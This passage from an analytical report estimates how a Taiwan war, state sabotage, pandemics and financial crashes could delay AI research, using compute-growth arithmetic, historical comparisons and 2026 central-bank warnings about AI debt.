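In this example, a complete halt to chip production only halves the speed of progress. After two years without new chips, effective compute would be 9 times its starting level rather than 81 times. Reaching that level would have taken one year with normal supplies, so a two-year interruption would cause a one-year delay.

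The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 9× | 3.8 months |
| New chips fall to a tenth of normal, first year | 3.6× | 6.5 months |
| New chips stop | 3× | 7.6 months |
| New chips stop and 10% of old ones fail each year | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| New chips stop and methods improve at half the usual pace | 1.7× | 15.1 months |

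Even a small surviving supply of chips helps at first. When the stock triples in a year, new chips add twice the starting capacity, so a tenth of the normal supply still adds 20%. Factories in Arizona and South Korea could realistically provide such a supply during the first year of a war.

The last row is the most important, because progress in methods may depend on the supply of chips. Researchers find improvements by trying many ideas on small models and then testing the promising ones on larger models, where some fail. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could still run as many experiments as before, but not larger ones. They might run out of ideas that can be tested at the existing scale and then slow down.

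Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had put at 22,000-fold. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help larger models more, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This is some evidence that such innovations would yield less on a fixed stock of chips than they have in the past.

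Laboratories could also limit the damage to research by reassigning some of the many chips they use to serve customers. If research's share of the chips rose from half to three-quarters, researchers would have 1.5 times as much capacity, a gain equal to about four and a half months of normal growth in the stock. Scarcity would also give laboratories a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, as US export controls have already done for some Chinese developers. However, armies might requisition chips, and moving chips away from customers could reduce the payments that fund much of the research.

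The example wrongly treats the world's chips as one pool. A Taiwan war would probably hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones at first, relative to their usual growth, because Chinese companies already make do with fewer TSMC chips. Some of the lead in AI could therefore move to China even as progress slowed everywhere, unless the war also shut down China's own chip factories or cut them off from foreign machines and parts.

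### Deliberate sabotage

The Gulf strikes were part of a wider war, but a government might also attack AI research to stop the research itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers already have the means and a motive for such an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

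Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has a strong reason to stop a rival that seems close to building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The rival could use it to dominate every other country, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. AI projects are also easy to harm. The state could begin by spying, then bribe insiders or use hackers to spoil a training run without being noticed. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or bomb the data centre. Since each side knows that the other could do this, Hendrycks and colleagues expect both to hold back from a race for sole control. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

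They want governments to make this stand-off more stable, for instance by agreeing on which kinds of sabotage count as less serious and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. If they are right, the threat of sabotage alone could slow the most ambitious projects for years.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that the scheme depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. Governments can use spies and satellites to count chips and power lines, but a breakthrough in methods may leave no visible trace. A government could therefore miss the moment to act, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Nuclear deterrence was easier because a missile launch is hard to hide and nobody had to judge how advanced a computer program was.

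The strikes of March 2026 give Arnold's objection some support. The RUSI analysts think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centres it hit. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's programs run, and they can move those programs between countries. A state that wanted to stop a particular AI project would face the same difficulty, though a very large training run is harder to hide or move than a military database.

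The effect of sabotage also depends on the target. Destroying one company's cluster would probably delay that company by months but leave its rivals' clusters intact. A hidden fault in the training code might do more harm if it spoiled months of work before anyone found it. Neither attack would remove the published methods or open models, so an attacker who wanted to stop the whole field would have to keep attacking, or else target the chip factories and makers of chipmaking machines that everyone relies on. Attacking those would hurt the attacker too, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a much larger war.

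### When war speeds up research

War can also bring scientists far more money than they get in peacetime. Fear of Germany and Japan led the United States to set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941. It spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies. Its researchers developed much better radar and a fuse that set off a shell near its target, and they helped bring penicillin into mass production.

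Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, asked whether this did lasting good. They used the agency's records to see which counties had received work in which technologies, then compared the counties' patents before and after the war. Counties that had done more wartime research in a technology went on to patent much more in it, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. They also gained more high-technology jobs and new companies. The money created centres that kept attracting people and firms after the contracts ended.

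This is good evidence about where invention happened, but weaker evidence that the war raised invention as a whole, since some of the engineers and money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the war did more harm than good to American manufacturing. By his estimates, the sector's productivity fell between 1941 and 1948, because companies had to switch abruptly to weapons and then back, and shortages repeatedly interrupted their work. The government also kept more than 11,000 wartime patent applications secret, and Daniel Gross found that this made other inventors slower to build on them.

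A government at war today would probably spend heavily on AI, and might fund projects that no company could afford. American factories in the 1940s were beyond the reach of enemy bombers and could produce radar sets within months of being funded. But in a war over Taiwan, laboratories would have far more money and almost nowhere to buy new chips. The extra funding would help AI research most in a war that spared Taiwan, or in one that gave governments several years to build chip factories and train people to run them.

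## Pandemic and the AI workforce

A pandemic would not damage data centres or chip factories, but it could leave them without the people who run them. COVID-19 is the only recent pandemic large enough to learn much from. It closed most of the world's universities for months, yet two of the most important results in AI research came out in 2020.

### What COVID-19 did to research

In *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,535 senior scientists in the United States and Europe in mid-April 2020. Nine in ten said their institutions had closed to all but essential staff. Respondents' average working week had shrunk from 61 hours to 54, and the time they spent on research had fallen by 24%.

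Chemists, biologists and others who needed a laboratory lost 30 to 40% of their research time. Computer scientists and mathematicians were among those who lost least, because they could do most of their work at home. Scientists with a child under five lost about 16 percentage points more research time than otherwise similar colleagues, the largest effect of any personal characteristic in the survey.

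*Loss of New Ideas* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 and found that scientists were working only 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic. But among those who did not study COVID-19, new projects fell by 36% in 2020, while publications fell by 9%. Most scientists started about three projects in a normal year, so this was a loss of about one each. The fall in new projects was similar in almost every field, so computer scientists seem to have started fewer even though they kept most of their hours.

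Gao and colleagues suspect that scientists missed out on the chance conversations that start projects. Outside COVID-19 research, the share of co-authors who had never worked together fell by about 5%. These findings are correlations, based partly on scientists' memories of their own work, so they do not establish the cause. But they are consistent with the idea that experts gather in one place partly to learn what nobody has written down.

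This kind of damage doesn't always show up in the number of papers published. *Impact of COVID-19 on Astronomy* (2022) compared 25 countries and found that most published more astronomy papers during the pandemic than before, while the number of new authors fell in most of them. Established astronomers may have been writing up old data. The longer-term evidence is mixed. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) concludes that the pandemic expanded collaboration between institutions but weakened some of the creative benefits of meeting in person.

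OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020. OpenAI must have designed the model and collected the data before the lockdowns, so GPT-3 mainly shows that a team could finish a project from home. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence that AI research continued during the pandemic. DeepMind entered it in an international contest that ran through the summer of 2020, and in November the organizers announced that many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. But DeepMind had also started this work before the pandemic, and we can't tell from either success how many AI projects never got started that year.

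### The chip shortage of 2020–22

COVID-19 also contributed to a worldwide chip shortage. Chipmakers were already struggling to get equipment and components in 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US firms have just five days of semiconductor supply*. The pandemic then shut factories while people at home bought more electronics. Storms, fires and energy shortages closed other plants.

By 2021, demand for chips was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. The typical company that used chips had less than five days' supply in stock, down from 40 days, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*. The department was campaigning for $52 billion in subsidies, so it had a motive to stress the danger, but its figures came from more than 150 responses to a request for information. Carmakers suffered most visibly, losing about $210 billion in revenue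 in 2021, according to Leonhardt's *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (2022).

The worst bottlenecks were in older kinds of chips, such as those that control car systems or manage power, rather than the advanced processors used to train AI models. AI companies were still somewhat exposed, because servers also need cheap power chips, but the shortage did not stop them from training larger models.

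Taiwan's good luck and strict border controls also helped. Only seven people there died of COVID-19 in 2020, so the pandemic never seriously strained the island's chip factories. In June 2021, the chip-testing company King Yuan Electronics had to stop work for two days after an outbreak among its migrant workers. A few more outbreaks like that could have made the chip shortage much worse.

### If a pandemic killed as many people as the Black Death

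Most people of working age who caught COVID-19 survived. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), by the COVID-19 Forecasting Team, estimates that before vaccines were available, an infected person's chance of dying was 0.06% at age 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90.

If a laboratory employed 1,000 people aged 30 and all of them caught COVID-19, the expected number of deaths would be 0.6, compared with 400 at the Black Death's average toll of about 40%.

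*Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* summarizes studies of skeletons from a London plague cemetery, which suggest that older adults and people already in poor health were at greater risk of dying. Historians had long thought the Black Death killed indiscriminately. The findings are also hard to reconcile with Pamuk's view that people of working age suffered most. But even if the young died at a lower rate than average, a disease that deadly must have killed a great many of them.

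Such a toll would also destroy tacit knowledge. Suppose a chip factory has 500 difficult steps, and only three people fully understand each one. If each person has a 40% chance of dying, the chance of losing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the factory would lose every expert on about 32 steps. At the COVID-19 death rate for 30-year-olds, the factory would almost certainly keep at least one expert on every step.

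### Staff who cannot work from home

Robots carry wafers between machines in an advanced chip factory, and filters keep the air extremely clean, but people still have to repair the machines. These workers share changing rooms, canteens and often dormitories. The factories also rely on visiting specialists from equipment makers such as ASML. During COVID-19, some of them guided local engineers by video, which works only if skilled local engineers are available.

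Power grids depend on a much smaller group, the control-room operators who balance supply and demand around the clock. They sit close together and take a long time to train. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) describes how PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, protected its operators. PJM turned its training simulator into a third control room, able to run the whole system if the others failed. For 11 weeks in 2020, it kept a group of operators in isolation to work from this room, and it isolated operators again that winter. Meanwhile, 90% of PJM's employees worked from home.

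This worked well and would probably help in a worse pandemic too, at least for a few months. PJM's region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, so AI depends heavily on a few dozen operators. But isolation is harder for the crews who repair power lines or refuel nuclear reactors. Refuelling happens every 18 to 24 months and needs hundreds of specialists working close together.

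Data centres need fewer people, but they were short of staff even before COVID-19. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek et al., 2025) cites a survey in which most data centres had trouble keeping enough operators and technicians. Tired or inexperienced staff make more mistakes, and human error played a part in more than 70% of the outages surveyed. Backup generators can cover a power cut only as long as workers keep delivering fuel.

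Drivers, pilots and dock workers move goods between all these places. Chips often travel in the holds of passenger planes, and airlines grounded many of those planes in 2020. Cargo planes replaced some of the lost capacity, but they also need healthy crews.

Protective equipment would be scarce in an extreme pandemic. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that about 27 million American workers would be vital and would need 33 million high-quality respirators in the first three months. Only about 7 million respirators would be quickly available. Their smallest version of the vital workforce includes half of essential energy workers but only 10% of critical manufacturing workers other than those who make protective equipment. Chip factories would have to compete for places in that 10%, and most governments would probably put food and medicine first.

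Fear can also keep people at home when a disease is rare. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people were afraid of infection. Ebola infected far fewer Liberians than COVID-19 later did, but it killed a far larger share of those it infected. In a pandemic that was both deadly and widespread, many technicians would reasonably refuse to come to work.

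### Can AI models replace the missing researchers?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, which might make them less vulnerable to losing staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main programs in May 2026. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic has continued to grow exponentially. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

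These figures are self-reported, and the 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Code is also a poor measure of independence, because a person may still choose the problem, check the result and decide what to try next.

Suppose Anthropic lost 40% of its researchers. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads could continue without them, only the other 74% would shrink, and total research would fall by 0.74 × 40%, or about 30%. If the work Claude leads still needed as much supervision per project as it does now, research would fall by the full 40%. At present, automation might therefore prevent at most a quarter of the loss. If models led 90% of the work and needed no supervision, research would fall by 4%.

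Automation helps much less with physical work. People still have to replace cables and pumps, repair cooling systems, maintain chipmaking machines and deliver fuel to generators. If a tenth of a cluster's chips failed each year, a company could leave the broken ones switched off and lose only about 5% of its capacity in six months. A broken cooling system, however, could stop the whole site within minutes. A laboratory that replaced its researchers with AI models would therefore depend even more on technicians and power workers, whom the models cannot yet replace.

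### Engineered pandemics

People could also cause a pandemic deliberately or by accident. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill, such as matching a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

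If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 3% at the lower figure (1 − 0.997¹⁰) and 14% at the higher one. TIME reported that AI models had passed the virology test by April 2025, although most of the forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. The higher figure may therefore be closer to what they would estimate now, but since they misjudged AI progress so badly, they may have misjudged the risk as well.

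More recent assessments also raise concerns. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, made AI a priority after a public meeting in June 2026. The Commission judges that language models can now give meaningful technical help to someone trying to engineer a pathogen.

Sceptics point out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that few people want to commit one, and those who do rarely have the skill and resources. AI might supply some of the missing skill, but nobody has seen an AI-enabled attack large enough to settle the argument. AI could also help to develop vaccines faster. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million in government funding, aims both to counter AI-enabled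 attacks and to speed up vaccine development, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

An epidemic's size matters as much to AI research as its probability. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people, 70 times the forecasters' threshold of 100,000, but AI research continued. Most of the 3% or 14% risk therefore probably comes from epidemics too small to do AI research much harm. The danger is a much deadlier disease, which would be an unusually severe common shock. The Black Death took about six years to cross Europe, but air travel could carry a new disease to every major AI centre within weeks, and a deliberate attack might give even less warning.

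A smaller epidemic could still halt some AI research if people blamed it on AI. Governments might order laboratories to stop training new models, even if every researcher was healthy.

### How severe a pandemic would have to be

A laboratory short of researchers slows gradually, but a power station can stop if too few operators come to work. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) notes that power and wastewater plants probably need a minimum number of staff to run, and cites a New Zealand government forecast that up to 40% of workers could be absent in a pandemic. Serious disruption might begin well before absences reach that level. Rensselaer's *When Natural Disasters and Pandemics Strike Together, Expect a Slow Recovery* (2021) describes a computer model of a pandemic and a storm striking the same American coastal community, in which the greatest disruption came with the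 loss of the first 25% of workers. The storm makes that figure too pessimistic for most places, but a pandemic can last long enough for equipment to break down without a storm.

The following ranges are rough judgements, especially for absences and delays:

| Severity | Working-age people who die | On-site staff absent at the worst point | Probable effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like COVID-19 | Well under 1% | 5–15% | Fewer new projects; delays of up to a few months |
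| Like the influenza of 1918 | About 1% | 15–25% | Late chips and unfinished data centres; delays of up to a year |
| Several times worse than 1918 | 3–10% | 25–40% | Power cuts and rationing; delays of several years |
| Like the Black Death | 30–50% | More than half | An interruption of a decade or more |

The most important boundary is between the second and third rows. In the first two rows, most absent workers return with their skills. From the third row on, failures could start to cause one another, because people without water or electricity are more likely to fall ill, which leaves fewer people to restore the supply.

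Published methods and model weights would survive a pandemic as deadly as the Black Death, and scarce labour would make AI more valuable to the survivors. But fewer people would be left to maintain and pay for the infrastructure that AI needs. Egyptian villages had a similar problem after 1348, when they had fewer people to dig their canals but as much digging to do. A power grid needs nearly as much repair when half its customers have died, and a chip factory that cost $20 billion to build needs a very large market to recover that cost.

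## Financial crisis and the money behind AI research

In a financial crash, some of the companies that employ AI researchers and own data centres might run out of money, even though the researchers would still be healthy and the data centres still standing. Computing is by far the largest cost. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest networks of data centres, are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI buildings and equipment across 2025 and 2026, according to *Progress and peril* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a forum for the world's central banks.

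A crash could start outside the AI industry, for example if a war over Taiwan frightened investors or higher energy prices pushed up interest rates. It could also start within the industry, if customers spent less on AI than investors expected. This second kind of crash would be an external shock to a laboratory whose own research was going well, though not to the industry.

### How a crash would reach a laboratory

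Falling share prices make new capital more expensive. Suppose a laboratory needs $50 billion. If investors value it at $450 billion before they put the money in, its owners would have to give up a tenth of the company. If they value it at $100 billion, the owners would have to give up a third, and may decide to spend less instead.

More expensive borrowing would hurt data centres, because developers borrow to build many of them and then lease them to a hyperscaler for years. According to Business Standard's account of the BIS report, these leases contain exit clauses. If a tenant leaves, the developer still has to repay the loan, so in a crash lenders might refuse to finance new sites until they knew which tenants would stay.

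An AI laboratory short of money would probably cut research before it cut the service it sells. Suppose it spends $40 billion a year: $15 billion on computers that serve customers, $20 billion on computers for research, and $5 billion on staff and everything else. Customers pay it $25 billion, and investors provide the other $15 billion. If the investors stop and the laboratory cuts only research computing, its spending on that falls from $20 billion to $5 billion, a cut of 75%.

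Cheaper computing could reverse this result. If a crash left data centres half empty and halved rents, serving customers would cost only $7.5 billion. The laboratory would have $12.5 billion left for research, which would buy a quarter more computing than the original $20 billion did. But this works only if customers keep paying the old prices and the laboratory is free to pay the new rents. Many laboratories may not be, because they have promised to buy computing for years ahead.

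Researchers would start to leave if they had fewer experiments to run and their shares were worth much less than when they joined. Those who went to a richer rival would take their tacit knowledge with them and continue the work there. But if every laboratory were cutting back at once, some would leave the field.

### Money that goes in a circle

If one AI laboratory gets into financial trouble, others probably will too, because they share investors and suppliers. In circular financing, a chipmaker or large cloud company invests in a laboratory, which then spends the money on the investor's chips or cloud computing. If the laboratory fails, the investor loses both its stake and a large customer.

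The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals in its October *Global Financial Stability Report*. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, the deals involved about $300 billion of shares, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. The article warns against adding the three figures together, because the same dollar can appear as an investment and later as a purchase.

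Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a much lower figure for the shares in November, just over $100 billion. He was counting investments in laboratories and cloud-computing start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The IMF may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Barr said these investments are small for the companies making them but critical for the companies receiving them.

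### Who could keep paying

Microsoft and Alphabet earn large profits from software and advertising. If their share prices halved, they would still have as much cash to spend this year as before. Companies that rent out AI chips bought with borrowed money are much more vulnerable, as are laboratories that spend more than they earn.

The difference has narrowed. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish account of the European Central Bank's November review, reports that most hyperscalers are spending more on AI this year than their operations bring in. They are therefore borrowing too, but to grow, so in a crash they could build less and keep running what they have.

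One reason they spend so much is that each expects only a few winners. The BIS used a model of such a contest to show how companies can reasonably spend more than is good for all of them. In a simple textbook version, n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each company then does best by spending

V(n − 1) ÷ n².

If five companies compete for a prize of $1 trillion, each spends $160 billion. Together they spend $800 billion, which leaves a surplus of $200 billion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $700 billion, they lose a total of $100 billion, although each spent the sensible amount for the prize it expected.

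Weaker borrowers' cost of capital rose significantly in the months up to November, and they were turning to more complicated loans, according to a speech by Barr quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026). Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had about 15% of their loans in AI by June. Some were becoming choosier about data centres, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

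### What the central banks and the IMF reported in 2026

The IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) quickly became more worried about the AI boom as borrowing grew. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that equity was financing most of it, so a downturn would not necessarily spread to the financial system. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin of January 2026, still judged the risks moderate. By June the BIS listed doubts about the sustainability of AI investment as one of four threats to the world economy, and in October the IMF warned that borrowing could make a downturn much worse.

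The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) described the June warning as being about a bust that could disrupt credit as much as the 2008 crisis did. The BIS itself compares the investment boom to the canals of the 1830s, Britain's railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Each had a real technical breakthrough, attracted more money than it could repay, and ended in a recession.

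Press figures for AI debt range from about $300 billion to more than $4 trillion. The Bank of England figures below come from Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* and the Chinese-language World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, with an earlier estimate from the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*. The Federal Reserve figures come from UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*.

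| Amount | Institution | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $305 billion | Bank of England | Bonds that hyperscalers will issue in 2026 |
| $450 billion | Bank of England, earlier estimate | AI-linked borrowing worldwide |
| $680 billion | Federal Reserve | Debt issued for advanced computing by October |
| $800 billion | Federal Reserve | Ordinary debt of seven companies by the end of 2026 |
| Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | The same companies' other commitments |
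| Over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt and other commitments together |
| Over $4 trillion | European Central Bank | Technology giants' other commitments alone |

The "other commitments" are promises that do not appear as debt in a company's accounts, such as leases that have not started, contracts for electricity, and guarantees of the resale value of used chips. The Federal Reserve's two totals add up to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's. The European figure is over $4 trillion even though it leaves out ordinary debt, so it probably covers more companies or more kinds of contract.

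None of the trillion-dollar figures is a forecast of losses. A guarantor pays only if the chips sell for less than promised. The Federal Reserve adds up future payments at face value, though at 5% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth only about $61 today.

Estimates of the economic damage also differ. The IMF modelled a scenario in which disappointing AI profits lowered world output by 0.4%, investment by 1.3% and consumption by 0.6% by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British output by up to 2.2%, LBC reported in *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

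Britain is unlikely to be five times as exposed as the rest of the world. The Bank's scenario seems harsher than the IMF's, since the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports that bond market turmoil accounts for about half of the damage and share prices for only 36%. The IMF noted that heavy borrowing could worsen its own result.

Banks are fairly well placed to survive such a crash. Barr said that he was less worried about direct losses, because debt still financed only a limited part of the boom. He also said there might be no crash at all. His main concern was hedge funds that buy shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, lenders demand repayment and the funds have to sell, which lowers prices further. The IMF's example, reported in Realtid's *IMF*, is the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had to sell AI holdings after losses in July.

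### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in companies that supply AI equipment had been weakening since June, according to Goldman Sachs. The sharp fall began on 29 October. By 20 November the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, had lost 13.6%, according to NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026). It lost more than 5% on the last day.

The immediate causes had little to do with research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal, and the American financial regulator began investigating the company's accounts. Democrats did well in the midterm elections, and many places held votes on restricting data centres. Investors were also growing impatient for profits.

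Reports of the size of the fall seem to conflict. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, an AFP story, says that seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks. World Journal reports a similar loss for all Nasdaq companies combined in a single week, and says they soon recovered part of it. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* says the Bank put the fall in major share indices at only 4 to 6% over three months. The Bank measured from well before the slide, when prices were below their peak, and included companies outside technology.

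The fall had not visibly reduced spending by the end of November. Anthropic raised $91 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, the day before the worst of the fall. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion to pay for access to chips in the same week. The Bank of England expected the industry to need even more money in 2027.

This is only weak evidence that spending can withstand a crash, because companies order chips and start buildings many months ahead. If boards had lost confidence in November, the cuts would appear in the 2027 budgets. The fall was also mild compared with those of 1929 and 2000.

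### Invention during the Great Depression

The Great Depression was far worse than any financial crisis the central banks modelled. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and thousands of banks failed. Yet Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that the 1930s were the best years of the century for American productivity.

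The economist Alexander Field measured total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and machines cannot explain. Idle factories lower measured productivity during a slump, so he compared 1929 with 1941, when the economy had largely recovered. Outside farming and government, productivity grew about 2.3% a year over that period, compared with 2.0% between 1919 and 1929. Companies also hired researchers throughout. According to surveys, manufacturers' laboratories employed about 6,300 people in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940.

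Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer recalculated these figures in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019), with better data on workers' education and on more industries. They found slower growth and rejected the claim that the 1930s were the century's best decade. Productivity still grew, but some of that growth came from new public roads and from 1920s inventions that companies were only then putting to use. It is therefore better evidence that progress continued than that people kept producing new ideas.

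Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, compared companies with research laboratories in counties where many banks failed with those in counties where few did. Local banks had lent to both groups before the crisis. Companies in the worst-hit counties then produced fewer patents, and later inventors cited those patents less. The damage was greatest in industries that needed expensive equipment.

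Total invention held up because many companies with laboratories were in places with fewer bank failures or in industries that needed less capital. This is less reassuring for AI companies, which need enormous amounts of equipment and raise money from the same few markets wherever they are.

In *Crisis Innovation* (2020), Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti studied independent inventors, who still produced about half of American patents in the 1920s. They followed patents over a century and compared how patenting changed after the crash in areas where banks suffered more or less damage. Independent inventors in the harder-hit areas patented much less, and the decline lasted for many years. But their weaker ideas disappeared first, and the remaining patents were so much better on average that total later citations did not fall.

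Some of the inventors took jobs in established companies, which the crisis had hurt less, so the Depression partly moved invention from independent workshops to corporate laboratories. An AI crash could have a similar effect if researchers from failed start-ups went to Google or Microsoft. But it would be harder for a laboratory to keep only its best ideas, because nobody may know which training method is best until someone has paid to test it at a large scale.

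### What survived the dot-com crash

By financial measures, the dot-com boom ended in 2000, and its peaks were not matched for well over a decade. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003 and did not pass its old record until about 2018.

Internet use kept growing through the dot-com crash. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year both before and just after the crash, and American online shopping about doubled between 2000 and 2003. Amazon's share price fell more than 90%, but the company survived, partly because it had borrowed nearly $700 million a few weeks before the market peaked. It made its first full-year profit in 2003. Google had raised $25 million from investors in 1999 and was profitable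 by 2001. Anthropic's $91 billion could similarly help it survive if a deeper crash comes soon.

The networks stayed in use after their owners failed. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A company owned by the Singapore government bought more than 60% of it for $250 million, and the cables continued to carry traffic. Cheap fibre later helped video and cloud-computing companies grow.

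Research recovered unevenly. According to National Science Foundation figures, American companies' spending on research and development fell by about 4% in 2002 and was above its previous level by 2004. In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen found that swings in young companies' profits and share sales could explain most of the 1990s rise in research spending in the technology industries they studied. They found no such effect for older companies.

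Even a large laboratory that does good work can lose its funding when its owner is in trouble. Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor, belonged to the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, which shrank drastically when its customers stopped buying. By 2008, *Nature* reported, only four scientists were left in the lab's fundamental physics department.

### Would somebody buy the data centres?

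The optimistic case is that AI equipment would be too useful to leave idle. A hyperscaler with cash could buy a failed rival's chips at a large discount, as a Singaporean company did when it bought Global Crossing's cables. Governments also see AI as a matter of national power. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the Gulf's government funds, which invest for the long term, could make similar purchases.

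Chips would be a worse bargain than cables, which last for decades. If new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years, a chip that goes unsold for four years loses three-quarters of its value. The European Central Bank points out that much of the debt used to buy chips will still be outstanding when those chips are obsolete. Buildings and connections to the power grid would keep their value much better, and they are among the hardest things to get now.

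The likely buyers might also be in trouble. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explained that specialized assets sell cheaply in a slump because the companies that could best use them are usually in the same industry and short of money at the same time. Venice had the same problem when it needed skilled workers after the plague of 1630. Hyperscalers would have to honour their guarantees just as their stakes in laboratories lost value. Governments already have high debts, and American voters have shown little enthusiasm for data centres.

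Someone who bought a data centre cheaply after a crash might not continue the research, because running existing models for customers could be more profitable. Training a model much larger than the last one might earn nothing for years, and few investors would take that risk just after losing a great deal of money on AI. Chipmakers and memory companies would postpone new factories, so chips and memory could stay scarce for several years after demand recovered.

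Effective compute would still grow quickly after a severe cut in chip purchases, as long as methods kept improving at the usual rate. At the growth rates used for the Taiwan example, the stock of chips and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year. If purchases fell by 60%, the stock would grow by 80% in the first year instead of 200%. Effective compute would still reach 1.8 × 3 = 5.4 times its starting level that year, doubling every 4.9 months instead of every 3.8.

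The effect on research would also depend on what caused the crash. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than companies have planned, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If shares fell because someone had found a much cheaper way to train models, investors would lose money but research would become easier. If they fell because customers did not find AI worth paying for, the money for the largest training runs could disappear for years.

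In either case, the companies with profits from other businesses would probably end up with a larger share of the chips and the researchers. Research could then recover quickly from the crash but depend on fewer centres, so a later war or pandemic would do it more harm.

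## How likely a shock is to halt AI research, and for how long

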